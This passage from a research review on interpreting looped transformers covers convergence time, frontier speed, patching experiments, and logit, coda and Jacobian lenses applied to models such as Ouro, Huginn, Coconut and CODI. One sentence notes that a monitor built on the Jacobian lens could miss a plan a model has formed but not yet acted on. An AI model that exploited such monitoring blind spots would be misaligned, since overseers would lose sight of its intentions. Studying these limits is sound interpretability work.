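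No late measurement reliably ranked the networks by how well they generalised. Fifty networks solved enough longer inputs to be tested with one iteration skipped, and none of them failed an example it had otherwise solved. The similarity of successive Jacobians lay between 0.85 and 0.99 throughout. The rank correlation between generalisation and any of the similarity measures was at most 0.32 in absolute value. The proof is a plausible explanation because each iteration in the last third of the run changed the state by less than 1%, but Zhang and colleagues did not verify that the networks met its conditions exactly.

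Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, found something similar in networks that had to make a yes-or-no decision and remember it. All fifteen reached an accuracy of 1.000, but the fixed point for the losing answer stopped being an attractor in different ways as the evidence against it grew. In some networks, it merged with a saddle and vanished, as the lower attractor of the tanh map does. In another, it remained but became unstable, and nearby states began to circle. The amount of rotation in the Jacobian at the resting attractor did not separate the two kinds, because their ranges overlapped (0.067 to 0.140 and 0.098 to 0.190). To tell them apart, Kim had to follow the Jacobian while changing the input.

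A settled state also doesn't show that the iterations were useful. *LoopVGGT* (2026) repeats groups of layers in an existing vision model without retraining it. In one case, the change per iteration (one minus the cosine similarity of successive states) fell from 0.232 to 0.020, which looks like healthy convergence, but the model's score fell by 28.63 points. A settled state isn't always a sign of a correct answer either, as with the Equilibrium Reasoners. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on hard Sudokus, the size of the latest change predicted correctness no better than chance under one training method and perfectly under another.

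### Timing each answer

Zhang and colleagues instead measure when an answer becomes final. Let ŷᵢ(t) be the answer decoded at position i after iteration t of a run on an input of length n. The convergence time is

τ(n, i) = min { k : ŷᵢ(t) = ŷᵢ(T) for every t ≥ k }.

If the decoded answers at a position run 2, 7, 4, 4, 4, its convergence time τ is 3. τ is computed only for inputs that the network solves, and its largest value over all positions is tracked as n grows.

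If τ stays flat, the network either uses a shortcut, such as counting all the ones at once, or refines all positions together. Logarithmic growth indicates a parallel scan. The 2022 paper *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* constructs one in which each position combines its result in layer l with the result 2ˡ⁻¹ places earlier. Each layer doubles the number of inputs a result covers, so 64 inputs take six layers. Linear growth indicates a serial algorithm, which would need 64 iterations for the same inputs if it processed one per iteration.

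In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) applied similar reasoning to ordinary transformers. A probe at layer l should identify a share of states proportional to l if the model works step by step, and proportional to 2ˡ if it uses a scan. They found that the models used scans, sometimes combined with a simpler shortcut, and found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

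Zhang and colleagues calibrated τ on a network that had to work serially, because they revealed each bit of a string only at the iteration with the same number. Its τ rose by exactly 1.00 iteration per bit. Their calibration for shortcuts is less convincing. They used networks that always ran 12 iterations, but τ still rose by about 0.4 iterations per bit over the narrow range of lengths these networks solved, although the 12-iteration limit means this growth has to stop. So τ clearly detects a serial algorithm, but a moderate slope over a few lengths is hard to interpret.

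### The frontier and its speed

In the main experiments, each input was a sequence of rearrangements of four or five objects. At every position, the network had to report the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The S₄ task used all 24 ways to reorder four objects. The A₅ task used 60 of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and S₅ used all 120.

In every network that learned the task on S₄ or A₅, the correct answers extended a few positions further along the sequence with each iteration. Zhang and colleagues call the edge of the solved stretch the frontier. Within each network, the frontier's speed v, in positions per iteration, was nearly constant across input lengths.

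The number of iterations allowed in training set this speed. A network that must solve n positions in T iterations needs a speed of at least n/T. For S₄, required speeds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 produced median speeds of 0.51, 1.00, 2.00 and 4.00. A power law fitted to 23 networks gave an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.04, where 1 means that actual speed is exactly proportional to required speed. Slower networks would have failed in training, so the surprising result is that the networks were no faster than required. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that training could find faster solutions as easily.

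Retraining strengthens the evidence that speed depends on the iteration budget. Further training with fewer iterations raised the speed of A₅ networks from 1.0 to 2.0 positions per iteration, and further training with more iterations slowed S₄ networks from 2.4 to 1.2. But the law has limits. A₅ networks reached only about 2.5 when they needed 4. Networks that tracked odd and even counts never went slower than 1 to 1.5, perhaps because attention can combine several bits as easily as one. Given more iterations than they needed, these networks finished early, which explains why skipping a late iteration did no harm.

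A steady average can also hide uneven steps. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a network to follow eight links through a graph in eight iterations. The network's decoded answer mostly advanced one link per iteration on some inputs and two on others.

Ordinary transformers tend to learn scans on such tasks, so sharing the weights seems to change which algorithm training finds. Zhang and colleagues also gave looped networks the position labels that a scan would need, and the serial frontier remained. They then compared shared layers with separate layers at the same total depth and parameter count. On A₅, all nine runs with three or more separate sets of weights failed to learn the task.

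### Changing one position at one iteration

Because τ depends on decoded answers, it could track something that the rest of the network does not use. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one iteration and let the run continue. The change never affected earlier positions. It spread to later positions that the frontier had not yet reached, but later positions that were already solved kept their answers. The boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved at the speed the team had measured from the decoded answers. Repeating the test on separate parts of the block showed that attention in its first layer carried nearly all of the effect between positions.

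The networks stored their results in two ways. In most of those tested, replacing the state at a solved position permanently destroyed its answer, with a damage score of 0.95 to 0.99. In one A₅ network the score was only 0.02, because the next iteration repaired the answer. When the researchers copied the solved part of one input's state into a run on another input, an S₄ network kept the copied answers at 97 to 100% of positions, while the A₅ network returned to its own answers at 99% of positions. Disturbing a settled state would not reveal the order of the computation either, because solved positions no longer respond to their neighbours and no effect would travel along the sequence.

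Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, ran a stricter test on a different task, where a simulator can calculate the correct result of any change. Each input contains the rules of a small machine and 32 symbols for it to read, and the answer at position k first becomes correct at iteration k. The researchers replaced the state at position 8 after iteration 8 with the state from a run on different symbols. All 24 later positions then followed the other run's exact continuation, in all 237 pairs and in each of ten networks.

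τ would not have revealed the algorithm in these ten networks, which were trained only on the last answer. Each answer appeared on time and then faded, so by iteration 32 almost no input had all 32 answers correct at once. Because τ requires a solved input and answers that no longer change, Zhou and colleagues instead record when each answer is first correct.

### Extra iterations help, then harm

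If a frontier has not reached the end of the input, more iterations should let it get there. Zhang and colleagues tested this at a fixed length of 32, a length used in training. The table gives the average share of correct positions.

| Iterations at test time | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, trained with about 8 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
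| A₅, retrained with about 8 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| S₅, trained with 32 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 | – |

The S₅ row closely matches a frontier that moves one position per iteration, since 4/32 is 0.125, 8/32 is 0.25 and 16/32 is 0.5. These networks had first learned to combine pairs, and training on S₅ failed without that step. The S₄ network gained 28 percentage points when it ran for twice as long as in training. The researchers turned this into a rule for stopping after n/v iterations, which came close to the best accuracy achievable with any number of iterations.

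The frontier accounts for the gains in the first two rows but not for the later losses. A network that loses correct answers is not at a stable fixed point, so the proof about late measurements doesn't apply to it. Comparing its late iterations could therefore be informative.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out one cause exactly, for a simplified attention block that learns which nodes of a graph are connected. Its state after t iterations is

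Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) (P^(3ᵗ) − E),

where P spreads information along the edges and E treats all pairs of nodes alike. Each iteration triples the distance that information has travelled. But training with few iterations leaves γ slightly below 1, so the part of the state that depends on the graph also shrinks. Suppose the factor in front of that part is 0.9 after the three iterations used in training. It is then 0.72 after four, 0.38 after five, 0.05 after six and 0.0001 after seven. As E takes over, unconnected nodes start to look connected. One block trained with three iterations on paths of four nodes solved paths of 16 nodes with six iterations, but failed with too few or too many.

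In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the loss of accuracy depended on which answers the networks were trained on. Networks trained only on the last answer were always right at iteration 32 but only 22% right at iteration 64. Those trained on one randomly chosen position per example were still 99.8% right at iteration 64. An answer computed at iteration 5 and graded at iteration 32 has to survive for 27 iterations, so this training teaches the network to preserve answers it has already computed. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with ordinary fine-tuning also lost accuracy when run past its trained depth, with a 77.2% drop on GSM8K, and attributes such losses partly to late drift.

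### A test against path independence

Anil and colleagues found that the asymptotic alignment score, their measure of path independence, predicts which networks generalise to harder problems. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the frontier in three groups of 16 networks. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seed. Zhang and colleagues made all the predictions from inputs of at most 32 items and tested them against accuracy on longer inputs.

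| Rank correlation with later accuracy | S₄ | A₅ | Odd or even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a 32-item input that the frontier completes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Asymptotic alignment score | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

The frontier was the better predictor in all three groups, but the comparison is not an entirely fair test of Anil and colleagues' hypothesis, which covers only networks that have already learned the training task. Many of the A₅ networks had not. If those networks settled on the same useless state from every start, they would still score highly, which could explain the negative correlation. The third group is the closest to a fair test, but its 16 networks are too few to say much about the gap between 0.58 and 0.21.

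The completed share of a 32-item input is also nearly a measure of accuracy, so its ability to predict accuracy on longer inputs is not surprising. The paper's main text gives the outcome lengths as 64 and 128, but an appendix gives them as 32 and 64. If the appendix is right, the predictor and the outcome overlap at length 32.

### Following links around a cycle

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied a task that asks only for the final answer, not the intermediate steps. A prompt lists the 16 links of a cycle in shuffled order and asks which node lies H steps from a given start, with H between 1 and 15. Each step depends on the result of the one before. Because the cycle closes, 15 steps forward end at the same node as one step back, so no question needs more than eight steps.

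The main comparison is between a looped transformer, with four layers that run eight times, and an ordinary one with 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model learned all 15 distances in 5 of 5 runs and the ordinary one in 0 of 5. At 0.0003, the ordinary model succeeded in 4 of 5 runs and the looped one in all 5. At 0.0001, each succeeded once. So the ordinary model can represent a solution, but it learns one under fewer training conditions. Weight sharing may not be the only reason, because the looped model also started with some of its output weights at zero. This technique is meant to stabilise the training of looped models and could have helped the model cope with the higher learning rate.

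To see how the models reached their answers, the researchers trained a probe for every layer and every step of the walk, using the state just before the answer. They subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels from each probe's accuracy, and counted a node as decodable if the difference was at least 0.5. The table shows the first layer at which each node became decodable on four-step questions, in one run of each kind.

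| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Ordinary, rate 0.001 (fails) | 27 | never | never | never |
| Ordinary, rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, rate 0.001, also trained on the outputs of layers 8, 16 and 24 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, the nodes appear one after another, whereas in the ordinary model that succeeds without extra training signals, they all appear in a burst near the end. The ordinary model's first 25 layers may still have contributed, because the probes read only one position. The model could have been combining links at other positions, as a scan would, before moving the result to the probed position.

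The staircase adapts to the number of iterations, much as the frontier does. On eight-step questions, the model with eight iterations took roughly one step per iteration, although the first step took about two. A model with four iterations fitted several steps into each. With 16 iterations, two of three runs finished by iteration 12. The third answered correctly although most of the intermediate nodes never became decodable, so the model can solve these questions without a staircase.

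The walk also leaves few traces in the final state. A probe could still decode a node for about two iterations after the walk had passed it, and then the signal faded. When the researchers stopped the main looped model early and applied its own output layer, that layer gave almost no probability to nodes the walk had already passed. This readout identified the current node at each stage in only one run per iteration budget, so it would have missed most of the staircases if used alone.

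For the patching test, Sesodia and colleagues ran the same model on two questions about the same cycle with different starting nodes. They copied the state at the answer from one run into the other and let the second run finish. In two of three runs, every answer followed the copied state if they copied it after the second iteration or later. In the third run, this didn't happen until the sixth iteration. The copied state therefore determines the answer well before the walk is over.

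A second test patched states between different cycles and mostly failed. If the state contained only the current node, the network should have continued from that node along its own cycle. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19% of cases. The state probably also holds information about the cycle it came from.

### What the known steps make possible

Both studies depend on knowing the correct result of every step. Zhang and colleagues could follow the frontier because each position has its own correct answer. Sesodia and colleagues knew which eight nodes to look for and in what order. Without this knowledge, nobody can say what answer a patched run should give, so a different answer shows only that the state matters.

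The same property may have led the networks to work in steps. Zhang and colleagues trained on the answer at every position. In the cycle task, the intermediate nodes of a long question are the answers to shorter questions that the network was also trained on. Sesodia and colleagues say that ordinary language training lacks these conditions, and do not claim that a staircase would form without them.

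*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studies a task a little closer to language. It uses looped models from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026). These models must combine facts stored in their weights, such as who performed a song and whom that person married. The intermediate entities again became decodable in order. In chains of ten facts, replacing only the part of the state that identifies the current entity redirected the final answer in 79 to 99% of cases. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same more than 99.5% of the time. In this model, the later computation therefore depended on the current entity and hardly at all on the route to it.

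Massoli and colleagues also found that the point at which an answer becomes readable is a poor indicator of how hard it is to compute. In separate models trained to recall single facts in eight iterations, the facts became almost fully readable 48% of the way through the run with 20,000 people to remember, and 84% of the way through with 100,000. But when every iteration was graded during training and had its own readout, nearly all the facts were readable after the first iteration.

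Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sesodia and colleagues tested a pretrained language model, and their networks had at most about 26 million parameters. One could measure convergence time in a larger model, since this needs no labels for the intermediate steps. But linear growth would be hard to recognise without knowing how many steps each problem takes. The largest looped models run only two to four iterations, so τ can take at most four values, which is too few to distinguish a scan from a serial algorithm.

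## Decoding the states between iterations

A researcher can read the words a lens returns without deciding beforehand what to search for. Lenses can therefore be used when a language model answers an ordinary question, for which nobody has a list of the correct intermediate steps.

### Three lenses

If h is the state at one token and W is the output layer's matrix, with one row for each word in the vocabulary, the logit lens computes

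scores = W norm(h),

where norm is the normalisation that most models apply before their own output layer. Researchers often report a word's rank, with rank 1 for the highest score. Barez and colleagues stress that the result is only a correlation, because the lens does not test what role the words play in the computation.

The coda lens is for models that run a few separate layers after the loop. Huginn has two, and if C stands for them, the scores are

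scores = W norm(C(norm(h))).

Applying the coda C at the end of an iteration gives what the model would write if it stopped there. But C consists of complete transformer layers that can do some calculation themselves, so the coda may have calculated a number that appears in this output.

The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what the rest of the network usually does to a state. For a source layer v and a later target layer t, one computes the derivatives of the target state with respect to the source state on many texts and averages them:

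Jᵥ = E[∂hₜ/∂hᵥ], scores = W norm(Jᵥ hᵥ).

Suppose layer v stores information in its second component, the output layer reads that information from the first, and the layers in between swap the two. The logit lens reads the wrong component, but the Jacobian lens corrects for the swap because its matrix Jᵥ includes it. The tuned lens learns its correction by training to predict the model's output. The Jacobian lens is computed only from the model's derivatives, so its failures can be evidence about how the model is built.

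### When the final word appears

After every iteration, a looped model's state is at the same point in the network as at the end of the run, so one can decode it with the model's own output path without approximation. Olszowiec and colleagues did this for eight looped models. In six of them, 76 to 89% of the answer tokens decoded after the first iteration already matched the final output. Huginn was the slowest, with only 33% matching after one iteration, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90%.

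Many of these tokens were probably easy to predict because the model could use the part of the solution it had already written. In most models, tokens in the prompt took longer to reach their final prediction than tokens in the answer. Once the top word was final, further iterations mainly raised its probability. In the six fast models, 73 to 88% of the total change in the output probabilities came after that point. Lens readings across iterations are therefore most informative for the minority of tokens whose top word still changes.

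Predictions decoded from later iterations were sometimes worse. On prompt tokens, where the correct next word is known, the two base Ouro models predicted best at iteration 3 or 4 and then got worse. The two versions with extra training in reasoning were usually best at the first or second iteration. By the sixth, their prediction loss was 5% and 22% higher than at the first. This test measures how well a model predicts given text, not how well it solves problems, but it rules out treating each iteration as an improved draft of the one before.

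### Huginn's readings depend on the layer and the lens

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for a hidden chain of steps in Huginn. They gave it 2,000 arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, and used instructions and four examples to make it answer without written working. Huginn ran 16 iterations and got only 19% of the questions right.

For 100 questions, the researchers tracked the rank of the word that Huginn eventually predicted. In ordinary transformers, the logit lens typically shows a rough guess that later layers refine. In Huginn, the rank rose and fell within every iteration, and the two lenses gave opposite results for the first and last of the four layers in the loop. The table shows some of the top-ranked words.

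| Layer in the loop | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1 | answer, clarification |
| Fourth | unity, friendships, impulse | 6, 5, 1 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output goes both to the coda and back to the start of the loop. The coda was also trained only on the fourth layer's output, which probably explains why it decodes the first layer so poorly. Applying a single lens to every layer would have made Huginn's computation look far more erratic than it may be.

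To look for a chain, Lu and colleagues chose the most readable layer for each lens and selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and that had a one-digit intermediate result. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, a step-by-step computation should make 6 rank high before 7 does. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two switched places at around the sixth iteration, which might mean that the model revised its answer, but they did not investigate this.

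The comparison word was "the", which is a weak control. All digits may rise together once a model has detected an arithmetic question, so a digit unrelated to the problem would have been better. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a chain could exist in a form their lenses miss. Their other evidence against a chain is that extra iterations helped little. On GSM8K without written steps, accuracy was 3.11% with 4 iterations and 4.93% with 32. With written steps, it was 24.87% under strict scoring.

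Lenses can recover a chain when a looped model has learned one. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small three-layer models to follow a series of relations from one entity to the next, with a loss only on the final entity. In one design, the logit lens at the answer position gave the correct current entity at every iteration, even on inputs longer than any in training. In another, each intermediate entity appeared at the position of its own relation, and the frontier of these entities advanced as in the networks of the previous section. Swapping states between runs confirmed that later steps depended on these entities in both designs. Lu and colleagues' result is therefore more likely due to something about Huginn, or to where they looked, than to a general failure of the logit lens inside loops.

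### Unrolling the loop

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares two looped models with an ordinary one. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 virtual layers. Huginn has 68 virtual layers when its four-layer loop runs for 16 iterations. Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary model, has 64 separate layers.

They fitted the lenses to each virtual layer separately, using 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. Standard recording software stores all executions of a layer under one name and keeps only the last, so it loses the states from earlier iterations without giving an error message. In Huginn's default mode, the software tracks no derivatives through the loop, so every Jacobian is exactly zero. Huginn also starts each run from a random state, so repeated runs on the same text differ unless one fixes the random seed.

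Wang and Reid first used a single lens with the final state as its target, as one would in an ordinary transformer. For Ouro's first three iterations, this lens returned mostly punctuation, partly because it averages derivatives across texts. If a change at some layer pushes the target up in half of all texts and down equally in the other half, the average derivative is zero even though the effect is strong in each text. This cancellation grows with distance from the target. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, Ouro's average Jacobian had a size of 1.24 one layer before the target and 0.13 to 0.3 more than one iteration away.

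Qwen's lens also weakens with distance, but it still recovers concepts from 39 layers away because a few directions behave consistently across texts. Cancellation alone therefore does not explain the punctuation, so Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to the end of each of Ouro's iterations. These lenses showed meaningful words from the second iteration onwards.

### "Italy" at Ouro's boundaries

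One prompt asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The model has to work out "Italy", which the prompt does not mention. In the middle layers of Ouro's first iteration, the lens gives "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second iteration it gives "Italy", which remains readable in the third and fourth. For an easier question, the answer "Paris" already ranks first at the end of the first iteration. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears by the end of the second iteration, but the answer does not settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

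Wang and Reid then tested whether the average Jacobian could carry "Italy" from one place to another, using only places where they had separately confirmed the concept was present.

| Path | Distance in virtual layers | Overall similarity (cosine) | Does "Italy" arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle layers to the end of the same iteration | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
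| Ouro, middle of iteration 2 to middle of iteration 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The path across Ouro's boundary preserves more of the state overall than Qwen's path does, but it loses the concept. Wang and Reid attribute this to training. Ouro's developers applied the output layer at the end of every iteration and trained all four results, so the state at the end of each iteration has to take a form close to output words. The next iteration converts it back into the form that the middle layers use. Logit lens results support this account. The lens's top word matched Ouro's final choice for 92% of tokens at the end of the third iteration, but for only 71% one layer before the end of the fourth.

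They conclude that the boundary destroys the concept and that each iteration computes it again. The lens results alone support a weaker claim, because Jᵥ is a linear average and could miss a concept that crosses the boundary in a form that depends on the text. The table also follows only one concept in one prompt. Their steering experiments, covered in the next section, are better evidence that later iterations recompute what earlier ones found.

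Ouro's boundaries let researchers fit its lenses with less memory. For any single text, the Jacobian of a long path equals the product of the Jacobians of its parts, but this need not hold for averages over many texts. For example, if two factors are both 1 in half of the texts and both −1 in the rest, their product averages 1, but each factor averages 0. In Ouro, multiplying the averages on either side of a boundary reproduced the average for the whole path with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00, compared with 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn. Researchers can therefore fit Ouro's lenses one iteration at a time and combine them, but they have to fit Huginn's from end to end.

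### Huginn's window of two iterations

Huginn's developers trained only the final output, and the state passes from one iteration to the next without being converted into words. A lens aimed at a given iteration works only for the one or two iterations before it. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens aimed at iteration 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at iterations 2 and 3. The lenses aimed at iterations 8, 12 and 16 ranked it first at iterations 7, 10 to 11, and 14 to 15, respectively.

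These windows show that "Tokyo" was available from early in the run until the end. If we had used only the lens aimed at the final state, the word would have seemed to emerge at iteration 14. A word can remain available without being stored in the state, and Wang and Reid's experiments with the injected input indicate that Huginn keeps regenerating it.

The plain logit lens also works on Huginn to some extent. Throughout most of the loop, its top word matched the word Huginn went on to write at 15 to 25% of positions, compared with 1 to 7% in the middle of Ouro's iterations. This may be because Huginn's developers varied the number of iterations during training, so the output path had to handle states from many depths. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens worked best at the fourth layer of the loop, whereas Lu and colleagues got unrelated words there. Wang and Reid averaged over all positions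 in ordinary replies, while Lu and colleagues looked only at the last token of arithmetic questions, but it is not clear that this explains the conflicting results.

### A deeper network or one program run again

Wang and Reid find that a looped model can be described either as a deeper network that happens to reuse its weights or as one program that runs several times, depending on what one measures.

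Ouro's virtual layers that share weights are no more similar than others in their effect on the final output. The average Jacobians of two executions of the same layer had a similarity of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs of virtual layers. Similarity depended on distance, falling smoothly from 0.989 between neighbours to 0.087 between virtual layers 190 apart.

Each layer has a similar effect on the end of its own iteration from one iteration to the next. In Huginn, lenses aimed at iterations 8 and 12 had a similarity of 0.9991 when compared at equal distances from their targets. Shifting one lens by one iteration reduced this to 0.43. In Ouro, the average similarity was 0.885 at equal distances and 0.716 at unequal distances.

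The two results are compatible. If one iteration has the Jacobian J, a change made with n iterations to go affects the output through Jⁿ, and J⁴, for example, can be very different from J. A layer's effect on the answer therefore depends on when it runs, even if its effect within an iteration stays the same.

Wang and Reid attribute the repetition to the shared weights, but a layer's Jacobian also depends on the state it receives, so shared weights alone do not guarantee a match, as Ouro shows. Convergence probably explains much of Huginn's 0.9991 similarity. Huginn's state changes little late in the run, and as the previous section showed, measurements taken at a fixed point agree whatever happened earlier. Ouro fits this explanation too, because its similarity rose to 0.988 between the third and fourth iterations, where its output had nearly stopped changing. Huginn's high similarity is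 therefore weak evidence of how it arrived at its answer.

In practice, a lens fitted to one late iteration will work for another. Probes can also transfer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a version of Ouro to predict whether an answer would be correct. Probes trained on the second or third iteration worked on the fourth without measurable loss.

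### Trends that come from the lens

Wang and Reid first used only four lenses for Huginn's 16 iterations, and their results suggested that content built up during the run. They asked the model what the largest land animal eats and counted how often relevant words appeared among the top eight at each virtual layer. The count rose steadily with depth, and 32 layers had none of these words. But the later layers were also closer to the targets of their lenses. When they added a lens for the end of every iteration, every layer had at least one relevant word and the steady rise disappeared. The count per iteration started at 21, then levelled off at 86 to 108 until it jumped in the coda.

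A similar problem affects estimates of how much a model holds in memory. When models were asked to keep lists of 20 words in mind, an average of 0.7 words were readable at a time in Qwen, 1.8 in Huginn and 2.4 in Ouro. A different way of extracting words from the same lenses gave 2.0, 3.6 and 4.9. Qwen, the largest model, scored lowest both times, so these figures probably reflect how readable each model's states are more than how much it remembers.

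Wang and Reid point to a limit that better extraction would not remove. The Jacobian lens is built from one state's influence on a later one, so information that a model holds but is not currently using contributes almost nothing to Jᵥ. A monitor based on this lens could miss a plan the model has formed but not yet begun to act on.

### What the output layer leaves out

All three lenses end with the output layer, which usually starts by normalising the state. Normalisation removes the state's overall size, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) give the same scores. Sharma and Vu (2026) call this a readout blind spot in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*. The loop may still depend on size, because the same update changes the direction of a small state more than that of a large one. For example, adding (1, 0) turns (3, 4) by 8 degrees and (30, 40) by less than 1.

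Two looped models, with 44 and 129 million parameters, were trained to run four iterations with no normalisation between them. Even with a loss after every iteration, the average size of the state reached 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger. Applying the output layer without normalisation, or adding a penalty on size, kept it below 100. The growth made the later iterations almost useless. In the smaller model, perplexity was 5.58 after one iteration and 5.59 after four, whereas it improved from 5.14 to 4.94 when the output layer was applied without normalisation.

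A lens would show these oversized states as a stable answer, which looks like convergence. The problem may not arise in models that normalise the state between iterations, such as Ouro. Sharma and Vu confirmed, though, that Ouro-1.4B's output layer is also insensitive to the size of the state. Multiplying the final state by anything from 0.1 to 10 left the prediction loss essentially unchanged. Recording the state's size alongside the lens readings is an easy precaution.

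Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, encountered this blind spot while studying how suddenly an answer appears. He trained a 30-million-parameter model on 2,000 invented facts, using Kohli and colleagues' recipe, and asked it questions that chain up to ten of these facts. The correct answer abruptly became the top-scoring one after one iteration on the shortest questions and after four on the longest. On four-step questions, it typically scored 0.8 below the highest-scoring wrong answer just before that iteration and 6.3 above it just after. Its odds against that answer rose from worse than even to more than 500 to 1.

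The top-ranked word changes at a single step even if the scores drift smoothly, so the timing alone doesn't show that the scores changed suddenly. Lam-Muir therefore compared the size of the jump with the changes at 71 steps where the correct answer came equally close to first place without reaching it. In 96% of cases, the jump was larger than the changes at 90% of those steps.

The state kept moving after the answer appeared, but 96% of this movement (in squared length) only changed the state's size, which the output layer ignores. An earlier analysis found that the state moved most slowly at the moment of decision. Lam-Muir withdrew that finding after rescaling the states showed that the slowdown came from changes in their size.

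The intermediate entities never appeared at the output layer. However, Massoli and colleagues had decoded such entities in order from models of the same design, and changing them redirected the answer. The model may therefore compute the answer gradually, in steps that the output layer does not show, even though the answer appears there suddenly. Lam-Muir's evidence comes from one small design and one set of invented facts, and he did not test whether the model uses the jump.

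### Models that feed hidden states back as tokens

Coconut and CODI are methods for training a language model to reason without writing out the steps. After reading the question, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a word, and repeats this several times before writing the answer. Each of these inputs, called latent tokens, occupies a new position, and later positions can attend to all earlier ones, so no single state settles through repeated updates. Researchers still decode latent tokens with the same lenses, and they have gone further in checking what the readings mean.

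Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with six latent tokens. They first tested the models with fewer latent tokens. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers with no latent tokens, so decoding the tokens could not have explained those answers. The models did need the latent tokens for school mathematics problems.

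For these problems, the researchers searched the lens readings for the expected working. Suppose someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The search starts at 70 and checks whether 30 and 40 appear among the ten highest-scoring words at earlier positions, then looks for the numbers that produce them. It found a complete valid solution for 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24 to 36% of the others. When the researchers searched for the workings of five unrelated problems instead, they found at least one in only 2 to 8% of cases.

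These rates depend on letting the search take starting numbers from the question. Without this, the rate for the best model, Coconut on GPT-2, fell from 93% to 65%, and the rates for the other three fell to between 8% and 17%. Those three models mostly had only intermediate results in their latent tokens.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also used a test that does not require knowing the solution. They changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For the best model, they could assemble a complete step-by-step solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. The decoded results therefore follow the problem closely, but the researchers note that this does not prove that the model uses them. All their models were trained on written solutions, which may be why the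 hidden states are so readable.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) examined whether readable steps come from feeding hidden states back. Their main control had the same training schedule as Coconut but used fixed, learned filler tokens where Coconut feeds back its hidden state. On graph puzzles, the control reproduced the pattern in Coconut's latent tokens that had seemed to show a search through several paths at once. On arithmetic, correct intermediate results appeared more often overall in the control's filler tokens than in CODI's latent tokens. A regular alternation between steps, another supposed sign of CODI's hidden working, also appeared in a GPT-2 trained only to write out its reasoning. Plain GPT-2 showed almost none of these patterns, so they depend on some training in the task.

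The readability of a model's intermediate results was also a poor predictor of how much its accuracy depended on the extra tokens. Removing the tokens reduced arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% in Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% in CODI. In the control with filler tokens, where the intermediate results were more readable than in CODI, accuracy fell only from 26.4% to 21.4%.

Each control in these two studies rules out a different mistake. Workings from unrelated problems test whether the search would find a solution in almost anything. Matched models without the feedback test whether the feedback causes the pattern, and removing the tokens tests whether the model needs them. Lens studies of looped language models have few controls of this kind. Wang and Reid compare Ouro, Huginn and Qwen, which differ in size, training data and training method as well as in how they iterate, so the comparison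 cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. They propose training matched models that differ only in what happens at the boundary between iterations.

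## Changing the state while the network is still computing

To test whether a network uses information that a lens or probe can read in its state, researchers edit the state during the run and see whether the answer changes. The result is harder to interpret in a settling network, because an unchanged answer may mean either that the information was irrelevant or that later iterations restored it.

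### How an edit fades

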